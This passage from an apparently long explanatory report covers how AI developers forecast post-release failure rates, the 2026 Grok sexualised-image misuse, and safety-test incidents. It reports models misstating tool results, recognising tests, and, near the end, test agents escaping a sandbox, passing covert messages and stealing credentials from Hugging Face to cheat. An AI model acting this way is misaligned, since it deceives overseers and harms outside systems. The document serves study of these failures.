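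Evidence from outside the company is mixed. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranked GPT-5.4 in the middle of ten models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least sycophantic. A Stanford study, described in Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, found that sycophancy was one of three known weaknesses that had grown worse in newer models across the industry. GPT-5 was probably a real improvement on GPT-4o, but sycophancy remains a problem.

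OpenAI also widened its tests to cover harms that flattery can contribute to. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut poor responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. It now tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, and before some releases it regenerates replies in real past conversations to estimate how often a new model will fail. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before its launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This resembles the promised alpha phase, though the partners may differ greatly from people who confide in a chatbot.

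The promise to block launches is the hardest to verify, because a launch that OpenAI blocked may never become public. OpenAI released at least two models despite worse results on relevant tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult mental health conversations fell from 94.4% to 88.3% between the October version of GPT-5 Instant and its successor. For emotional reliance, the share fell from 98.6% to 94.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that the share of replies that broke the company's rules in simulated conversations about self-harm tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Neither card has a section on sycophancy.

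The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so their failure rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI added that it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the August model on real users. As in April 2025, it released a model after a reassuring live test and a worrying result from other testing. But this time the live test counted harmful replies, which is much better evidence of safety than counting satisfied users.

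Like a drug trial, such a test can still be too small to detect a rare harm, and the GPT-5.1 card attributes the wide margins of error in its live measurements to this problem. OpenAI keeps measuring after launch, when it has far more conversations to count, but by then some users have already received harmful replies.

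## Forecasting how often a model will fail after release

A live test exposes some users to the harmful replies that a developer wants to count, and tests with deliberately difficult prompts do not measure how common those replies will be in ordinary use. The rate matters at scale. In 100 million replies, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 appears 100,000 times, and one that occurs once in a million appears 100 times.

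Two developers have published methods for forecasting failure rates after release. OpenAI replays old conversations with the new model and counts its failures. Anthropic uses a small test to measure how close a model comes to failing, then extrapolates to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI calls its method *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

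1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model acting as grader checks every reply for each listed fault. The share of replies with the fault becomes the forecast of its rate after release. The researchers then freeze the forecasts and the grader's instructions.
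5. After the release, the same grader checks replies from real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model about a tax form and then wrote, "Are you sure about the deadline?" The new model receives the conversation up to and including that question and answers it. If the new model falsely claims to have checked a government website in 30 of 200,000 replies produced this way, the forecast for that fault is 15 per 100,000 replies.

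Freezing the forecast protects it from hindsight bias, since nobody can adjust a prediction to fit a result they have not seen. The forecast can also turn out to be wrong, whereas a score on a fixed set of test prompts does not commit the developer to any claim about what users will experience.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. It covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. The rates below therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

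### The test on GPT-5.4

The researchers forecast the rates of 20 faults in GPT-5.4, including hateful content, help with crimes, and lies about what the model had done. They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One relied on the difficult prompts OpenAI already used for its system cards, which covered nine of the faults. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

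The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time in the categories of content the difficult prompts covered, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts themselves. Across all 20 categories, it got the direction right for 84% of such changes.

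The first two percentages represent 12 and 7 of only 13 changes, four of which came with GPT-5.4. The researchers worked out the other nine after the models had been released. Three of the six wrong results from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the scores would be 9 and 7 out of 10. Missing such changes is still a real weakness, because the rate of extremist replies rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4.

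A developer deciding on a release does not know which rates are about to change, so the comparison across all 20 faults matters more. There the simulation did not beat the guess that rates would stay the same (*p* = 0.66). Some of the forecasts were excellent and others were poor, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
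| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's forecast was equivalent to 1,700 cases per 100 million replies, but the actual rate was 35,200, about 21 times as high. Assuming that the rate would not change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

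The researchers had chosen a scoring rule in advance. If the grader finds a fault in *K* of *N* replies, a forecast *p* scores

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]

A lower score is better, because it means the forecast gave the real count a higher probability. With 35 cases of calculator hacking in 100,000 replies, the simulation's forecast scores about 386 and GPT-5.2's old rate scores about 330. The researchers averaged the differences over all 20 faults. The *p*-value of 0.66 means that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

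A forecast of no change is hard to beat when fault rates stay nearly the same. The simulation came closer than that forecast on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. The average also depends heavily on the most common faults, and would have favoured the simulation if false statements of fact had been left out. With only 20 faults, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage, but the study gives no good evidence that the simulation has one across faults in general.

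### When the forecasts were fixed

The team made the forecasts in the table after GPT-5.4 was released. It had registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team later found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, including a GPT-5.2 rate copied as 74 instead of 267.7.

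| Version of the analysis | *p* against "no change" | *p* against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts were still made without knowledge of the outcome, but only the March forecasts could have informed a decision to release. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either of the simpler methods. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against difficult prompts does not count as confirmation, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. They published all three versions, so readers can see how much a copying error affected the results.

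Public accounts were more favorable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the methods only on faults whose rates changed substantially. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions the 92% figure but not the failure to beat a forecast of "no change". OpenAI also reports a median error of 1.5×, so if the true rate were 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. That is accurate enough for many decisions, but a developer cannot tell beforehand which forecast will be wrong by a factor of 21.

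### Why some forecasts were wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things than they did with the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. With the conversations matched, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation.

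Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Had the simulation been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the software that ran ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. This explanation is plausible, and a forecast for a later model could test it.

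The mix of conversations mattered less but was not negligible. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Changes to the instructions that ChatGPT receives may explain part of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think it would have been better to use only the latest ones.

Tool use is harder to test. A coding agent's next step depends on which files exist and what a web service returns, but an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. Its researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database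 of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

A judging model then saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. However, the judge and the stand-in were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed.

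### Finding faults that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not know about it before the release. When the researchers later simulated that release, the automated audit detected the hacking. This is the only new fault they know of from the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is encouraging but is weak evidence of how many subtler faults the audit would find.

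The audit found no new faults in real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any fault that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 conversations. A fault with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in that sample, and would very rarely appear fewer than ten times. So the result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 has no new faults more common than that, if the audit is as sensitive as they assumed. OpenAI says it can measure known faults down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages.

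The sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have been common enough for this method to measure, but it is not among the 20 listed faults. The list does include two related faults, encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions. To count sycophancy, someone would have had to write grader instructions for it, or the audit would have had to identify it as a fault.

### When a model recognises a test

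If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the developer may measure good behaviour that disappears after release. Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests. Many were recognisable from their exam-style questions or from requests to produce a file called "solution".

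GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it was often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The similar rates are strong evidence that replaying real conversations removes the obvious clues that a conversation is a test. They do not show how much those clues had been changing the model's behaviour, which is harder to measure.

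The researchers also used a model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Several of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning. To decide whether a model lied, for example, the grader looks there for signs that the model knew the truth. If a model stopped revealing its intentions in that reasoning, the grader would miss the fault both before and after release, so the forecast would still look accurate. This is already a practical concern, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

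### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the test with the same data. The researchers therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let others read what they wrote.

With 100,000 of these old conversations, the average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for OpenAI's recent data. The forecasts also identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These results are surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, and they give outside auditors a rough way to check a company's claims about ordinary chat.

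Public chat data predicts failures much less accurately for newer uses. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times as large for six faults linked to tools and long tasks as for the other faults. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6× to 4.0×.

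Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, had also scored 11 of these models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, so the match could mean that ordinary conversations provide some evidence about serious risks. It could also mean that both methods mostly measure a model's general quality. Sheahan and Carroll say they do not know which explanation is right. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured other OpenAI models.

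### Extrapolating from near-failures

A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million replayed ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method from Anthropic for estimating such risks from a much smaller test.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so one that refuses once may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by giving 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model used the word it rated most likely at each step, it complied with 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

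Let *p* be the chance that a query elicits the harmful behaviour. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest *p* belongs roughly to the "1-in-1,000 query", and the tenth highest to the "1-in-100 query". The developer wants to know how high *p* will be for the worst of 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues first convert each *p* to a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. It is useful because of a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If *ψ* is the score of the 1-in-*n* query, then

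log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

and therefore

*ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with the sign of *b* reversed, apparently by mistake. They find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

In an invented example, the 1-in-100 query has a *p* of one in a million and the 1-in-1,000 query has a *p* of one in 10,000. These two points give *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.5.

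| Query | *p* | −log *p* | *ψ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 6.14 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.09 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to *ψ*, which is the same as dividing −log *p* by 1.5. The testers would probably have seen no harmful answer. But the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about once in 60 tries, so someone who sent that query 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

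The method can also estimate the risk from many queries that are each fairly safe. If 100,000 people each sent a query with a *p* of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 63%.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

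The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are usually worse than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

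Measuring *p* takes a lot of computation, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, without counting the same advice in different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and checked them for a key term. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would elicit the term in more than half of its answers.

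The method did worse in a later test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real WildChat messages that the dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. With 44 test prompts, the true worst-case probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

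These figures are larger than the typical error because they come from whichever number of later prompts gave the worst result for each model. A test of 44 prompts is also smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used, and an offensive first word is a minor harm. The errors can go in either direction. For other measures, such as the length of a reply, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts from 5,000 prompts were too high on average.

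Schwarzer and Niekum explain why this can happen: the highest scores may not follow a straight line, and the test may lack a rare kind of query that matters later. Suppose that one query in 5,000 uses a trick that almost always works. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line describes only the harmless majority. About 20 of every 100,000 queries after release would use the trick. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on each topic in the same way, which probably made their set more uniform than real users' messages and easier to extrapolate from.

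No forecaster can deduce a hidden group of queries from data that contains no trace of it, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to fail more predictably. On the toxic messages, a gentle version of this training cut the squared forecast error to about a third. Stronger training ruined the models they checked, which mostly answered ordinary questions with asterisks.

Other researchers have worked on measuring small probabilities directly. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, but it requires access to the model's internal values, which outsiders lack for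 most leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) deals with models whose internals are hidden, though the work so far covers only overlong and repetitive replies.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst *p* among queries they had set aside, and report that the forecasts were reliable. The test was easy for two reasons. They had made 25 rewordings of each request and split them at random, so versions of the same request must have ended up in both the set they measured and the set they predicted. The predicted set was also only slightly more than twice as large as the measured one.

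### New uses, determined attackers and slow effects

Both companies' methods assume that future queries will resemble past ones. If a new model can do things the old one couldn't, such as book travel or run a laboratory instrument, people will make requests that appear nowhere in the sample of old conversations. A small trial release would help by supplying some of the new conversations before most people have access.

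Attackers break the assumption deliberately. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change *p* by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, *p* rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An attacker who keeps rewording a refused request is looking for such a jump, and may find in an afternoon a query that ordinary users would send once in many millions of queries. OpenAI therefore describes simulation as a complement to red-teaming. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

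Deployment simulations miss slow effects for a different reason. The grader judges one reply at a time, and the new model writes only one reply in each conversation. In early trials, having the model write several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were of faults that a grader can see in a single reply. If a student learns less because a chatbot does the homework, or someone gradually stops seeing friends, every reply may be polite, accurate and within the rules. To detect such effects, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with people who did not use the chatbot, as in a long drug trial.

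## Sexualised images made with Grok, a misuse that had been predicted

Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X.

Replaying old conversations helps a developer that does not know how its next model will fail. But in this case, journalists had reported the same misuse of Grok more than seven months earlier.

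### What the product allowed

People could already make such images with "nudification" apps, but they had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and then publish it elsewhere (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). Grok combined these steps in one public exchange. It had been replying to users in conversations on X since December 2024, and in December 2025 xAI gave it new image-editing abilities. Users could then type a request under any photo and get a realistic altered version, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*.

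*Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photo of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day, she got notifications that strangers were asking Grok to strip her to a bikini in the photo, without her consent.

The flood of sexualised images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, The Decoder reports. On 2 January India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing about obscene images, and Musk made his first comment on the trend, a laughing emoji, according to Futurism. About a week later X stopped Grok's account from making images for non-paying users, but they could still use the editing button and the separate Grok app. On 14 January the company said it would no longer let X users edit pictures of real people to put them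 in revealing clothes.

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder reported the group's counts, which were used to calculate the 95% intervals in the last column.

| | In the sample | Estimated total | Range from sampling error alone |
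|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images that probably show children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

Mistakes in sorting the images could matter more than sampling error. The Center used AI to help with the analysis, and a person's age is hard to judge from a picture. If the analysis had wrongly labelled one in 400 of the other images as a sexualised image of a child, about 50 of the 101 would be errors. Nobody can tell from the images who had consented, either. But the estimate leaves out everything people made in the separate Grok app.

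The New York Times separately estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). According to The Nightly's *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the newspaper used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and then people checked a selection. The scale is fairly certain because two groups using different methods both arrived at estimates in the millions. The number of images of children is much less certain, but even if four in five were misidentified, more than 4,000 would remain.

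The restrictions did not end the misuse. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of those examined) a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. The daily share stayed in the low single digits on most days, with no sign that the misuse was ending.

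The 65% and 3% rates are not directly comparable, because the Center counted every sexualised image and Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that succeeded. Fontana's team could not retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X had removed some of them. In June Grok was still hosting sexualised images of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made such images even when the user said the subject had not consented.

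### What people knew beforehand

Most of the evidence that this harm was foreseeable dates from before the flood:

- **Research on nudification tools.** Fontana and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, in which Gibson and colleagues examined 20 nudification websites and Williams examined 29 apps. Many of the websites targeted women. In the Grok conversations, about 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women or girls.
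- **An earlier scandal on X.** In January 2024 users spread AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift on the platform, and people reportedly viewed one post 47 million times before its removal. Microsoft changed its own image generator in response.
- **A test of X's complaints system.** Also in 2024, Qiwei and colleagues reported non-consensual sexual images to X as an experiment. X removed none of them within three weeks, but quickly removed images that the researchers reported as copyright violations.
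- **A report about Grok itself.** On 6 May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes in photographs, in public, on X.

An expert also told Vicens and Satter he had warned that Grok was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". His recollection agrees with the documents, though by itself it would be weaker evidence than they are, because he was speaking after the event.

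On 19 September 2025 the European Commission also sent X questions about Grok, including some about antisemitic posts by the chatbot, according to IT-Online. This shows that a regulator was watching Grok three months before the sexualised images spread widely, but not that it expected them.

Sir Ian Cheshire, who chairs the British communications regulator Ofcom, told MPs in October 2026 that "we did not know; it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He had just asked what Grok "actually" did with nudification, so he may have meant the technical details. He may instead have meant the misuse itself, which the press had described long before.

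In the terms used for the other cases, this was an unheeded warning. No published document proves that xAI's managers read the warnings, but a company can be expected to notice news reports about its own product. The scale is closer to a miss, since none of these warnings gave a number. A forecast of three million images in eleven days would have been harder to ignore than a general warning. xAI could have made its own forecast, because people had been making these requests since at least May. It could have counted them and tried them on the new editing tool before launch.

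### What X assessed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their services and reduce them. X has published three annual reports under this law. None of them assessed Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it.

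Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so the reports should have covered it. The Commission has not yet decided this, but her argument seems strong because Grok posts from its own account on the platform. If a company may choose what its risk assessment covers, it can leave out the new product, which most needs assessing.

The law also requires a platform to write a separate report before it adds a feature that critically changes its risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X wrote one for Grok, among other questions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

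British law has required platforms to assess the risk from illegal content since March 2025. They don't have to send the assessment to the regulator, Ofcom, unless it asks, as Ofcom confirmed in reply to a freedom-of-information request. X could therefore launch an image editor without showing anyone its assessment, whereas Merrell had to submit its evidence on thalidomide to Frances Kelsey before it could sell the drug.

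xAI also seems to have put few people on the problem. The Washington Post reported, from internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, as Vergnolle recounts. Other major AI companies applied stricter content filters, according to Brussels Signal (2026), so xAI could have copied an existing precaution. A perfect filter would be harder to build. Three-quarters of the cases that Fontana and colleagues found combined two or more kinds of alteration, and a filter has to judge the picture and the whole conversation as well as the latest request. Even so, an imperfect filter would have stopped many of the plainest requests.

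xAI's public replies explain little about what went wrong. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted in early January, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot can write such a sentence without anyone having investigated. xAI answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. This does not directly contradict the Center's estimate, which also includes sexualised images of children who are not naked.

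### Decisions and open cases

Authorities in more than a dozen places responded, but by early December 2026 few had decided whether X or xAI had broken the law.

| Authority | Action | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January and narrowed it to illegal content and complaints on 14 October | Open, with no provisional finding published |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Open |
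| Canada's privacy commissioner | Found in June that Grok's image generation had broken privacy law | Decided |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok in January | All three had restored access by 1 February |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices in February; Musk did not attend a hearing in April | No outcome known |
| British and Irish data protection authorities | Opened investigations in February | No outcome known |
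| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation in January | No outcome known |
| American courts | Received lawsuits from, among others, three teenagers in Tennessee and the city of Baltimore | No judgment known |

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, such as deceptive design. It ordered no immediate measures over Grok in January because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*.

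Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). A fine that size could change a company's incentives, but the threat weakens the longer a decision takes. Part of the delay is necessary for a fair process, because Ofcom has to give X a chance to answer any provisional findings.

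The British investigation also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act covers images that people can share with other users of a service, so Ofcom can investigate pictures that Grok's account posts on X. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Act does not generally cover what a chatbot makes in a private exchange, except to require age checks for pornography (Ofcom, 2026). Three days after that statement, it became a crime in Britain to create a sexualised image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. A user who asked the app for such an image was then breaking the law, but the Act did not require the company running the app to prevent it from being made.

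Jess Asato, a Labour MP whom Grok users had targeted, is trying to establish such a duty by asking the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards. Her case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU has changed its law instead. Since 2 December, its AI Act has banned systems made for this purpose and those sold without reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

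Vergnolle doubts that new bans help much if regulators do not enforce existing rules. That is a fair criticism of the Commission's slow progress on X. But the Digital Services Act places its risk-assessment duties on very large platforms, which many nudification apps are not, so the new ban fills a gap.

### The argument that users are responsible

X said that it removes illegal material and suspends the accounts behind it, and that anyone who gets Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. It is reasonable to hold users responsible, because a person chose each victim and typed each request, and we do not usually blame a camera maker for a voyeur's photographs. The misuse was also concentrated in the sample that Fontana and colleagues studied, where nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases.

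The same figures show that the company could do much more than anyone else. X could have found and suspended those nine accounts in a morning. A victim could only complain to X about pictures of herself, and X had ignored such complaints in the 2024 test. Suspending the accounts would have left the other four-fifths of the cases, and the police could not have dealt with all of those. By March, Irish police had 244 investigations involving Grok, about half of them concerning child abuse material, and users had made millions of images. The comparison with a camera also fails, because xAI's own computers made each picture and Grok's account published it.

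Blaming users is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The ISO/IEC guide puts design changes ahead of warnings, and a threat to suspend accounts is a kind of warning. xAI had less reason than an airline to follow that order, because the people harmed were often not the people it was trying to please. An airline that loses an aircraft also loses passengers and customers, but a woman whose photograph a stranger alters may never have used Grok, while the stranger may be a paying subscriber. In an audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, Lefkowitz argues that restricting image generation to subscribers made money from the feature without addressing the risk.

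Safeguards can stop legitimate users from editing their own holiday photos or mocking a politician. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk has accused the British government of trying to suppress free speech. A badly drafted rule could block satire. But users claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, about 4%. Refusing all 1,526 requests would have prevented more than 1,400 intimate images of somebody else, while inconveniencing a few dozen people who may have been editing their own photos.

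## Safety tests that harmed outside systems in 2026

People used Grok to harm others after xAI released its image editor, but AI models can also do harm before release. From July 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had broken into real companies' systems during safety tests, including some models that no customer had ever used.

The tests measured how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. Many were *capture the flag* exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of information on a machine in a simulated network and the model has to break in and find it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a released product from hacking, to find out the most the model can do. The main protection for outside systems is then the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which the model runs.

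### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a sandbox during a test it was running and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access but let them use an internal service for installing software, and they exploited flaws in that service to get online. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although each was meant to work alone.

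According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned in the models' messages during the attack, which suggests that the models went furthest when they could find no legitimate solution.

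OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams saw the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the models' activity crashed the software service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, because those in charge of the repair did not know what the other team had seen. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

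This warning went unheeded. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, reviewed the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May sighting and the June alert.

### The tests built by Irregular

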